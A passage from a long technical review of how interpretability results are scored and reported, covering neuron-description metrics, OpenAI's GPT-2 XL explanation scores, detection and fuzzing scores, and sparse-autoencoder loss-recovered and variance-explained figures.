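| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the label and the neuron agree. It barely changes from one description to another, because the label and the neuron are both "off" for almost every input. Rare concepts cause most of the failures in the two tests, and such concepts are common in practice, especially among sparse autoencoder features.

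Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on ideal neurons and on real ones from vision and language models. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every version. The five of 18 scores that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC, which is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for applying the description changes.

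The 90% is itself a cutoff, and moving it changes which scores pass. At 89%, a sixth score passes, a variant of AUPRC. At 94%, IoU and F1 fail. Every other score that failed at 90% got 60% or less in at least one version, so any cutoff between about 61% and 89% gives the same six scores. The main division between the scores is therefore fairly secure, but the exact list of five is not. The family of scores that includes CLIP-Dissect's own falls below that range, with 59% for extra labels on real neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues call it borderline because it passed with some settings.

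They describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable. Cosine similarity passed both, but its result can change a great deal when the same constant is added to all of a neuron's activations. With cosine similarity, CLIP-Dissect also named only 15.9% of final-layer neurons correctly. That result relied on CLIP's estimates instead of true labels, so a score that works with good labels may still work badly with the labels available.

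Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose correct descriptions they knew to measure how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation got 0.88, IoU and F1 got 0.81, and recall got 0.67. Precision, which had failed the missing-labels test, got 0.80, almost the same as IoU.

A score that passes a test can also fail it when the inputs are chosen differently. Correlation failed the extra-labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues took half of the inputs from those that activated a neuron most and the other half at random. Oversampling the top inputs makes correlation behave more like recall.

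Neither test determines where to put a cutoff for "interpretable". IoU and F1 always rank descriptions in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). But a description with an IoU of 0.4 has an F1 of 0.57, so it passes a cutoff of 0.5 only if the score is F1. Two researchers could therefore use equally good scores and the same cutoff on the same neurons but report different percentages.

### Ratings beyond the top pictures

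*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) had already shown how quickly people's understanding of a neuron fades for pictures that activate it less strongly than its top ones. Without any written descriptions, each participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more. The study collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine image networks.

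Participants were right about 80% of the time on the easiest version, where guessing gives 50%. Larger networks and larger training sets did not help. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old at the time, even though the largest had 13 times as many parameters.

In the easiest version of the experiment, people chose between two of the most extreme pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks with less extreme pictures, and performance dropped sharply even when those pictures came from the 99th percentile of activations. The units people understood best in the easy version were not always the ones they understood best in the harder versions. The choice of test pictures therefore affects which units count as interpretable, as well as how many. The finding about scale is also limited, because seven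 of the nine networks were tested only with the easy version.

*Beyond Top Activations*, whose final version appeared in 2026, scores descriptions by correlation across the whole range of activations. Having people label all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures would cost about $600 per description, so it uses an image model to pick the most informative pictures and corrects the calculation for the uneven sampling. Three raters marked which of 180 pictures showed the concept, at a cost of $2.16 per description.

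Raters' mistakes are a serious problem for rare concepts. The study estimated that raters were wrong about 23% of the time. If 50 of the 50,000 pictures show a concept, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 38 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. The study therefore combined several ratings with a starting estimate of how likely each picture was to show the concept.

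It compared five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a newer design). Linear Explanations, the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations, did best. Two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they described the pictures that activated each neuron most too specifically. The best average correlation was only about 0.2.

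In the same study's automated scoring, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of neurons in the last block of the ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.19 with the neurons' activations. Squaring this suggests that a typical description accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in activations. Evaluators had originally rated the descriptions in that block 0.70 out of 1 on average. Both results can be right, since the rating covers ten pictures and the correlation covers thousands. Labelling errors also lower the correlation, and a one-word description doesn't specify how strongly a neuron should respond. Still, it would be a serious mistake to read the 77.8% as the share of neurons whose behaviour a single word explains.

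The new scores also depend on how the ratings are combined. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the first version of the same study, combined them in two ways. One gave every picture the same starting probability of showing the concept, and the other took that probability from an image model. For Linear Explanations in the vision transformer, the average correlation was 0.15 with the first and 0.24 with the second. A cutoff of 0.2 would reject the first result and accept the second, although both come from the same neurons, descriptions and raters. Linear Explanations ranked first either way, but in the ResNet-50 the method in second place changed.

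## OpenAI's 0.8 cutoff for explanations of GPT-2 neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The idea came from Cammarata, who later made the 90% estimate. They graded the descriptions using correlation, which later passed both sanity tests. The result was much less encouraging than the 90% estimate. OpenAI announced that over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly.

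OpenAI's announcement called the neurons above 0.8 "well-explained", but when other researchers checked a sample of them, the descriptions were often wrong. Even this low figure may therefore overstate how many neurons were well explained.

### How simulation scoring works

GPT-2 XL processes 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, while a program records how active every neuron is on every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 then receives the five excerpts with the highest activations and writes a short description, such as "days of the week". *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the format of these excerpts as a long list of tokens with an activation beside each one.

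In the next step, called simulation, GPT-4 gets the description and some new excerpts, but no activations. It predicts how active the neuron will be on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens.

The scoring used ten excerpts per neuron, five that strongly activate it and five random ones. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that a few random excerpts alone would not give a representative sample of a neuron's activations, because most neurons are rarely active.

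Bills and colleagues also used a stricter score. They replaced the real activations in GPT-2 XL with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed, compared with the change from mean ablation. This score works like loss recovered, but it took a lot of computation, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### What a score of 0.8 means

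According to OpenAI, a score of at least 0.8 means that GPT-4 judged the description to "account for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". One way to interpret "most" is to square the score, which is a correlation between predicted and actual activations. A score of 0.8 then means that the predictions, once rescaled to fit as well as possible, account for 64% of the variance in the activations.

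But "most" could also mean anything over half, which corresponds to a score of 0.71. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* reports that about 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, score above 0.7. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) count about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, that score 0.8 or more. Lowering the cutoff by 0.1 therefore triples the number of neurons counted as explained. The count of 1,700 is consistent with OpenAI's "over 1,000", but *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure as approximately 1,000, which makes the share look smaller than it was.

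Almost all neurons fail at either cutoff. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) used OpenAI's released data to calculate an average score of 0.160 for a sample of 400 neurons. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the early layers, so a study of early layers alone would find a higher percentage. Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these combinations averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons.

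The 64% applies only to the ten test excerpts, which contain 640 tokens. Half of those tokens come from text chosen because the neuron is strongly active there, so the score is a poor measure of how often the description would be wrong in ordinary text.

Chen also tested a rule that used no description, only the fact that OpenAI's files list the five top excerpts first. The rule predicted 1 for every token in those excerpts and 0 for every other token. It averaged 0.227 and scored higher than GPT-4's token-by-token predictions on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it had not seen the order of the excerpts.

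This matters less for neurons above 0.8. If a neuron is either on or off, and is on for one token in each top excerpt, Chen's rule would score only 0.09. To reach 0.8, GPT-4 would have to find the right tokens as well as the right excerpts.

### Errors in the highest-scoring descriptions

Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words or phrases. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to check whether those tokens fit the description. They reviewed the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

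The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. More than a third of the phrases that fit a description did not activate the neuron, and half of the tokens that activated it did not fit the description. One neuron's description was "the word 'most' and words related to comparison", but the neuron was active on "most" in "for most people" and not in "the most talented artist".

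The descriptions still contain information. When Huang and colleagues paired them with randomly chosen neurons, F1 was 0.00, compared with 0.56 for the matching neurons. When they fitted the activation threshold to the data instead of setting it at zero, F1 was 0.60 for the matching pairs and 0.29 for the random ones. When they tested groups of 16 neurons, combining the activations with fitted weights, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. The advantage of the matching descriptions therefore ranges from 0.56 to 0.04, depending on the test setup.

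The main test was stricter than OpenAI's claim. Huang and colleagues took each description to mean that the neuron is active on everything that fits and on nothing else, and they counted any activation above zero as active. OpenAI had claimed only to account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. If a neuron activates strongly on one kind of text and weakly on a mixture of others, a description of the first kind would have low recall without contradicting OpenAI. The precision of 0.64 is harder to defend, because phrases lower precision when they fit the description but do not activate the neuron at all.

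Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original explanation score. Within this sample, a description with a score of 0.95 was no more reliable than one with 0.8. But the sample contains only high-scoring descriptions, and restricting the range of scores weakens any correlation. If the correlation across all neurons were 0.6 and scores in the top group varied a quarter as much as scores overall, the correlation in the top group would be about 0.18.

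The observed −0.1 is lower still, and with 300 neurons chance would usually shift it by no more than 0.11 either way, so the restricted range probably doesn't fully explain it. The audit did not include neurons with low scores, so researchers would have to run the same tests on those to find out whether a neuron at 0.8 is better described than one at 0.2.

### Why broad descriptions can score well

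Huang and colleagues explain how a description can be half wrong and still get a perfect score. In their example, a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The description has a precision of 0.5 if both years are equally common in the test, but the simulator makes a mistake only if one of the excerpts contains "2001".

If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of five random excerpts does is

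1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

So the description gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. This figure excludes the five top excerpts, which might also mention 2001 because they are about nearby years.

Finding one counterexample would not be enough to put the description below the cutoff. Suppose that "2000" appears once in each of the five top excerpts, and that the neuron and the predictions are either on or off. One wrong prediction among the 640 tokens would lower the score from 1 to 0.91. At least three wrong predictions are needed to bring the score below 0.8, and the probability that three of the five random excerpts contain "2001" is about 1 in 100 million. If the simulator instead read all of the text, and both years were equally common, the score would be 0.71, which is below the cutoff.

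The problem therefore comes more from the choice of test excerpts than from correlation itself. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with the description and looking for text that fits it.

### Do the described neurons affect the output?

A neuron can respond to a concept even if the model doesn't use that neuron to process the concept. Huang and colleagues tested this with tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced some neurons' activations with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If the model gets the year from these neurons, it should now answer 2001.

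The tests covered numbers, verbs, times and places, which account for about 27% of all the explanations. For each task, Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations tied them to the concept, then replaced the top 1%, 6% and so on up to 100%. On most tasks, replacing neurons picked this way changed the answer about as often as replacing random ones. For numbers, it changed the answer more often than replacing random neurons did, but much less often than replacing neurons picked by directly measuring which were active on the relevant words. Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

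These tests were not limited to neurons scoring above 0.8, so they do not show that the best-described neurons have no effect. OpenAI had also warned that its method describes only which text activates a neuron, not what the neuron does, and that a neuron active on full stops could be used to count sentences or to prepare for a capital letter. The result is mainly a reason for caution when using the descriptions to decide which neurons to change.

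### Detection and fuzzing scores

In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed two scores that take less compute. It gave the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but a simulator that predicted activity on every "stop" could still get a high correlation. Bills and colleagues had already noticed that their descriptions were often too broad, and had also found a "don't stop" neuron.

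In detection, a language model reads a description of a feature and several passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features by either method would cost about $125 with GPT-4o mini, compared with $4,700 for simulation.

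Both scores use balanced accuracy, which gives the "yes" and "no" passages equal weight. For detection, EleutherAI drew 50 active passages evenly from the whole range of activations, plus 20 random inactive ones. A model that always answers yes is right on 71% of these passages but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Guessing also gives 50%, so a detection score of 0.8 is 60% of the way from guessing to perfect and is not equivalent to a correlation of 0.8.

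Changing the scoring method can also change which features pass. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared scoring methods on 600 features. The rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.70 for fuzzing scores and 0.44 for detection scores.

Testing the full range of activations is a clear improvement, but random inactive passages rarely reveal that a description is too broad. If 0.1% of inactive passages contain a counterexample, a sample of 20 will include one about 2% of the time, and a sample of 100, the number Paulo and colleagues used, will include one about 10% of the time. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision.

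A scorer can also do well at fuzzing by counting marks. Chen found this in stored results for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions of features. Passages with wrong marks had 3.6 marks on average, while those with correct marks had 1.9. A rule based on how many marks the wrong passages had, without the text or the description, got a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that used both the text and the description got 0.838. When Chen made the numbers of marks match, the rule's accuracy fell to chance, while that of the only original scorer still available barely changed. That model was probably not relying on the number of marks, but the 0.838 alone could not have shown this.

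Detection and fuzzing are now common for SAE features, but some papers still use simulation. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used it with GPT-4o mini to compare the neurons of small models, and *NeuronScope* (2026) used it to grade descriptions of neurons with several meanings.

### The same neurons with a different explainer

An explanation score grades a neuron and a description together, so a better description can turn an "unexplained" neuron into an "explained" one. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model made by Meta. They sampled five descriptions of one neuron:

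| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| specific technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |

Only the last description passes 0.8. If one in five descriptions of this neuron passes, a researcher who generates a single description will probably call the neuron unexplained, while one who generates 25 and keeps the best has a 99.6% chance of calling it explained. Choi and colleagues kept the best of 25 for their published database. This is a reasonable way to find good descriptions, and it shows that a low score can mean the explainer missed a simple pattern. OpenAI also reported that scores rose when GPT-4 revised its descriptions or when a more capable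 model wrote them.

Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.61 for automatic descriptions of neurons and 0.55 for their own handwritten descriptions of the same neurons. These scores are higher than the 0.16 for GPT-2 XL, but the difference is not evidence that neurons have become easier to explain, because Choi and colleagues studied a different model, trained a simulator specifically for the task, and used 20 top excerpts for every five random ones.

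Lee and colleagues went back to the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They generated new descriptions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator for both. They also tried a simpler layout, which shows the excerpt as normal text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. The average scores were:

| Explainer and layout | Randomly chosen neurons | Neurons with original scores above 0.35 |
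|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original layout | 0.096 | 0.242 |
| GPT-3.5, simpler layout | 0.125 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4, original layout | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4, simpler layout | 0.124 | 0.225 |

Every neuron in the last column had once scored above 0.35, but all four averages are now below that. If none of the new scores were negative, an average of 0.228 means that at least 35% of the neurons in that row would now fail a cutoff of 0.35. This is likely because the simulator was weaker and because some neurons scored high partly by luck the first time. The simpler layout clearly raised the GPT-3.5 averages but made no significant difference for GPT-4.

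Five of the researchers also rated descriptions of neurons from the group scoring above 0.35 while looking at the neurons' activations. They gave GPT-4's descriptions in the original layout an average of 4.37 out of 5. People can therefore rate descriptions highly even when they score far below 0.8.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed only the explainer, from Google's Gemini Flash to GPT-4o-mini, and kept the same scoring model. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. For simulation scores, the answer was 57% in one model and 44% in another. If the 57% is treated as a correlation and the scores follow a bell curve, only about 37% of the features in the top tenth with one explainer would also be in the top tenth with the other.

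Detection was more stable, at 75% and 85%. But van der Ben and colleagues found that the two explainers could give similar average detection scores even when the most interpretable features differed between them. Two papers could therefore report the same percentage of explained features even if the explained features were different.

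## The claim that features recover 79% of a layer's contribution

Explanation scores measure one description at a time, but in 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried to measure a whole layer at once. They replaced the activations of a small model's neurons with a sparse autoencoder's copy and found that the copy preserved 79% of what the neurons contribute to the model's predictions. The result is now mostly of historical interest because researchers have since trained far larger autoencoders on far larger models, but others have used the same measure.

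The 79% measures how well the copy works, not how much of the layer anyone understands. The figure would also have been different if the researchers had removed the neurons another way.

### What the 79% measures

The model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with only one layer. That layer had an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a block of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues chose a small model partly because they expected it to have fewer features than a large one, and partly because each feature's effect on the model's predictions is easy to calculate.

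The "loss recovered" metric compares the rise in loss from using the copy with the rise from ablation, which here meant setting all 512 neurons to zero. The copy made by the SAE with 4,096 features raised the loss 21% as much as ablation did, so it recovered 79%. A larger SAE with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

Both percentages are shares of what the neurons contribute, not of everything the model does. When the neurons are set to zero, the attention block and the direct path from each token to the prediction still work, and the direct path can learn which token usually comes next.

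### How the zero point changes the percentage

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model has a loss of 3.00 and that the SAE's copy raises it to 3.21. The same 0.21 can produce very different percentages:

| What the rise of 0.21 is compared with | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the neurons to zero (loss of 4.00) | 1 − 0.21 ÷ 1.00 | 79% |
| Setting the neurons to their averages (loss of 3.50) | 1 − 0.21 ÷ 0.50 | 58% |
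| The intact model's own loss (3.00) | 1 − 0.21 ÷ 3.00 | 93% |
| Guessing equally among 50,000 tokens (loss of 10.82) | 1 − 0.21 ÷ 7.82 | 97% |

The second row is preferable to the first because of what setting the neurons to zero removes. The neurons in this model never output negative numbers, so their averages are above zero. Setting them to zero therefore removes both the information that varies from token to token and a constant amount that the rest of the model depends on.

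An SAE can restore the constant without using any features, because its decoder adds the fixed offset *b* to every copy. If *b* equaled the neurons' average activations, an SAE with every feature switched off would have a loss of 3.50 in this example. It would recover 50% under zero ablation and nothing under mean ablation, so 50 of the 79 percentage points would come from the constant. The real share could be larger or smaller, depending on how much mean ablation damages the real model.

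Bricken and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, where they write that a model with its neurons ablated "may be an especially bad baseline" and that they consider the percentage an overestimate. They also mention informal experiments in which they trained a model from scratch with a smaller block of neurons and reached similarly high percentages. A smaller network doesn't explain a larger one, so a high percentage doesn't by itself show that the features explain the layer.

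The last row of the table makes the result look best because almost any language model is much better than guessing equally among all tokens. A model that predicts each word from how often it follows the previous few words makes up most of the difference between such guessing and a modern model. If it had a loss of 5.0 in the example above, it would recover 74%. But it could not write a coherent page or answer an unfamiliar question, so the abilities people care about are mostly in the last quarter of that difference.

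The 79% figure avoids most of this problem, because zeroing the neurons leaves the simplest word statistics in place. The problem is worse when researchers replace the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed so far, including the identity of the current token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that the resulting loss is so high that even a copy that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can get a high score. The paper's own SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 98.2% by this measure.

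### The long tail of features

Bricken and colleagues advised readers to take their percentages "with a significant grain of salt". Their main worry was that a few common features account for much of the loss, and each further percentage point takes more features than the one before.

The two results suggest how long the tail might be. The larger SAE had 32 times as many features as the smaller one, but the unrecovered share fell only from 21% to 5.5%, a factor of about 3.8. If that share kept falling at the same rate, reaching 1% would take about 11 million features for a layer of 512 neurons. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, but they show why recovering 79% of the layer's contribution does not mean finding four fifths of its features.

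Weakening the penalty that keeps most features off also raises the percentage. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports results for SAEs that all had 131,072 features and the same number of training steps, but different penalties:

| What the SAE copied | Average number of active features per token | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of a one-layer model | 20 | 91.4% |
| | 39 | 96.4% |
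| | 100 | 98.3% |
| Neurons in one layer of a four-layer model | 26 | 88.4% |
| | 70 | 92.9% |
| | 264 | 96.8% |
| Residual stream of a four-layer model | 9 | 83.9% |
| | 33 | 90.4% |
| | 82 | 95.7% |

For the one-layer model, changing only the penalty reduces the unrecovered share from 8.6% to 1.7%, a factor of five. But following the model's reasoning on a single token means considering about 100 features at 98.3% recovered, compared with 20 at 91.4%. A percentage of loss recovered therefore means little without the number of active features.

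Even that number needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic found that training for twice as long with half as many features could cut the number of active features by 30% while changing the copy's error by less than 1%.

These results also suggest that the 11 million figure is too pessimistic. Anthropic had improved its training method since 2023 and reduced the unrecovered share to 1.7% without using more features than before. It is hard to tell from these results how much of the reduction came from better training and how much from the choice of penalty.

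### Exact activations instead of descriptions

In the test for loss recovered, the decoder builds the copy from the features' exact activations. The test doesn't use descriptions, so the result would be the same if nobody had ever looked at the features.

Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE has an unlimited number of features, but only one can be active at a time. This SAE could copy a layer perfectly by having a separate feature for every possible set of activations. It would recover 100% of the loss, but it would be a giant lookup table that explains nothing.

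Real features are far more informative than that, but their descriptions still lose a lot of detail. Bricken and colleagues wrote simple programs to recognise four kinds of text, and checked how well each program's output matched the activations of the corresponding feature. One kind was base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in a feature's activations that the program can account for:

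| Feature | Correlation | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 64% |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 55% |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 30% |
| base64 | 0.38 | 14% |

Bricken and colleagues picked these features because they were easy to analyse, so a typical feature might do worse. But the programs caused some of the mismatch. The base64 program also accepted another kind of computer code that has its own feature, and the DNA program rejected real DNA sequences with spaces in them. A careful written description could do better than either program.

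A more direct test of understanding would replace each feature's activations with activations predicted from its description. OpenAI had already done this for single neurons of GPT-2 XL. Bricken and colleagues considered doing it for a whole layer, but estimated that the simplest method would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens. At that rate, the 4,096 features behind the 79% would have cost about $500 to $1,000 per passage, and a reliable result would need many passages. The share of loss recovered from descriptions would almost certainly have been lower than 79%, but nobody knows by how much.

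There is still good evidence that the features are more than a convenient way to compress the layer. When Bricken and colleagues switched off the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. When they forced the base64 feature on, the model wrote base64. They had trained the SAE only to copy activations, without any information about the model's predictions, so it was not optimized to produce these effects. Anthropic later found in a four-layer model that changing a feature's activation affected the loss significantly more than expected by chance. The 79% therefore measures something real about the model, the fidelity of the features, but it does not measure how well people understand them.

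### How Bricken and colleagues rated the features

Bricken and colleagues used a separate test to find out whether the features made sense to people. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team had divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals. Jermyn looked at examples from different intervals and scored each interval separately, for a total of 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

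| What Jermyn scored | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Whether the tokens with high activations fit it | 0–5 |
| Whether the next tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those do not fit, whether their effects are clearly separate from the rest | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the fourth question applies only when the third does not get full marks. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a guess about what the neuron stood for.

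Bricken and colleagues write that, "very subjectively", they found features that scored above 8 quite interpretable, but they did not report what share of features passed this cutoff. A feature could pass with full marks for confidence and for its tokens plus a single point for being specific, even if its effects on the model's predictions made no sense.

The comparison with neurons does not depend on the exact cutoff. Given the medians, at any cutoff between 0 and 11, at least half of the feature intervals pass and at most half of the neurons do. Features also did better in an automated test, in which Anthropic's model Claude read descriptions of features and neurons and judged which tokens each would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

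An absolute share is much harder to defend. The study had only one rater, who was also one of its authors, and it sampled evenly across the activation range, which gives strong activations more weight than they have in ordinary text. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, notes that most activations are weak and that weak activations are less interpretable. Some features are consistent across only the top 60% of their range.

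Suppose 80% of the tokens that activate such a feature do so in the bottom 40% of its range. Then 60% of its range is interpretable, but only 20% of its active tokens are. Weighting by effect on the model's output would raise the interpretable share again, because the strong activations have most of the effect. All three percentages would correctly describe the same feature.

Claude's scores for predicting activations changed in a similar way. Features scored higher than neurons when half of the test examples came from across each feature's activation range, although features from a model with shuffled weights had an even higher median score. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the examples by how common they are in ordinary text, many features scored close to zero. They did not think this was a fairer test. Most features are active on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tokens, so a description that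 wrongly predicts activity on even a small share of the other tokens scores very low.

The percentage of features that are interpretable also depends on which features are counted. Neel Nanda repeated the experiment with another one-layer model and wrote, in a comment published with the study, that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. However, more than half of all the features were active on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens and had almost the same encoder weights, and Nanda could not work out what they represented. Counting them would put the interpretable share below 50%, even if every other feature were interpretable. Bricken and colleagues had left out their own rarest features, but these made up only 7% of the total.

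### Where the "70% interpretable" figure came from

Some people nevertheless attach a percentage to these ratings. Bronsdon writes in *A Review of Towards Monosemanticity* that human raters found 70% of the features interpretable. The article is on the website of Galileo, a company that sells software for testing AI systems, and its introduction includes the phrase "sparse autoencoders make AI 70% interpretable".

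The source of the 70% figure is unclear. Neither the study nor the announcement that Bricken and colleagues posted with it gives the figure, and Bronsdon cites no other source. A median of 12 implies only that at least half of the scored intervals were above 8. The true share could be 55%, 70% or 95%, and it would be a share of intervals, not features.

Other details in the article are wrong, which makes it more likely that the 70% is a mistake:

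| | Bronsdon's article | The study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | A purpose-built model with one layer |
| Activations copied | Residual stream | 512 neurons |
| Features | Nearly 15,000 | 4,096 in the SAE studied most closely |
| Raters | Several, with "high agreement" | One |

The features came from one block of neurons in one very small model, and they reproduced 79% of what that block contributed. If 70% of the features were interpretable, multiplying the two numbers would give 55%, but this would be the interpretable share of the block's contribution only if the interpretable features were exactly as important as the others. Nothing in the study supports extending these percentages to AI systems in general, such as by calling "AI" 70% interpretable.

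### Remaining loss as training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed reporting the quality of a copy in terms of training compute instead, meaning the computing power used to train a model. Language models trained with more compute get a lower loss. A developer with models of different sizes can plot their loss against their training compute, then find the point on the curve that matches the loss of the large model with an SAE's copy inside it. That point gives the training compute of a weaker model that predicts text equally well.

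OpenAI's SAE had 16 million features and reconstructed GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. When the reconstruction replaced the original, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, describes this as "roughly 10x less compute". The phrase is easy to misread as 10% less compute, which would be a much better result.

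This is the same SAE that recovered 98.2% of the loss under zero ablation. Together, the two figures allow a rough conversion between the scales. If every tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by the same amount, each 1.8 percentage points of unrecovered loss cost another factor of ten:

| Loss recovered under zero ablation | Equivalent share of GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|
| 99.8% | 77% |
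| 99.1% | 32% |
| 98.2% (the actual SAE) | 10% |
| 96.4% | 1% |
| 94.6% | 0.1% |

Real curves of loss against compute tend to flatten as compute grows, so only the middle row is reliable, and the bottom two are probably too harsh. The table still shows how much the first scale compresses differences between good and bad copies, but it does not apply to the 94.5% for the one-layer model, where zero ablation removed much less.

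Compute is a better scale for judging whether a copy is good enough to stand in for the original, because word statistics no longer take up most of the range. It also gives non-specialists a better sense of what is missing. But outside researchers rarely have the series of models needed to calculate it, and the result depends on how those models were trained. A better training method lowers the whole curve of loss against compute, so the same loss would correspond to less compute. And because the curve flattens, the same rise in loss means a larger cut in compute for a stronger model, so an SAE could look worse on a newer model even if it added no more to the loss.

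Two models with the same loss can also behave differently. GPT-4 with one set of activations replaced is still mostly GPT-4, and it may be much better at some tasks and worse at others than a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

A result reported in compute still measures fidelity rather than understanding, because the test uses exact activations. According to OpenAI, many of the GPT-4 SAE's features were hard to interpret, and some had no clear pattern. Gao and colleagues also found that explanations based on simple text patterns worked better when fewer features were active, although having more active features made the copy more accurate. Choosing an SAE for its loss alone can therefore make its features harder to explain.

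Researchers still use different measures. Gao and colleagues published their study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, while Bricken's thesis from the same year repeats the 79% and 94.5% figures, which use zero ablation. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues reported their 2.9% as a share of the intact model's loss. By that measure, the copy in the invented example raises the loss by 7%, which sounds much better than failing to recover 42% of the layer's contribution under mean ablation. Readers can convert between the two figures only if researchers also publish the losses.

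## Variance explained and the scores of random baselines

Variance explained compares an SAE's copy of a model's activations with the originals, so it is a more direct measure than loss recovered, which depends on what the copy does to the model's predictions. Scores above 80% are common, but they don't show that the SAE has found the real components of the activations. Grouping similar activations together can score almost as high, and so can an SAE whose features have to stay fairly close to random directions.

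### Two definitions of variance explained

The squared error of a copy is the sum of the squared differences between its numbers and the original ones. The usual formula is

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean)

Both averages cover all the tokens in the test, and the mean is the layer's average activation. A copy worse than always giving the mean gets a negative score.

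Some researchers divide first and average afterwards:

variance explained = 1 − average of (squared error ÷ squared distance from the mean)

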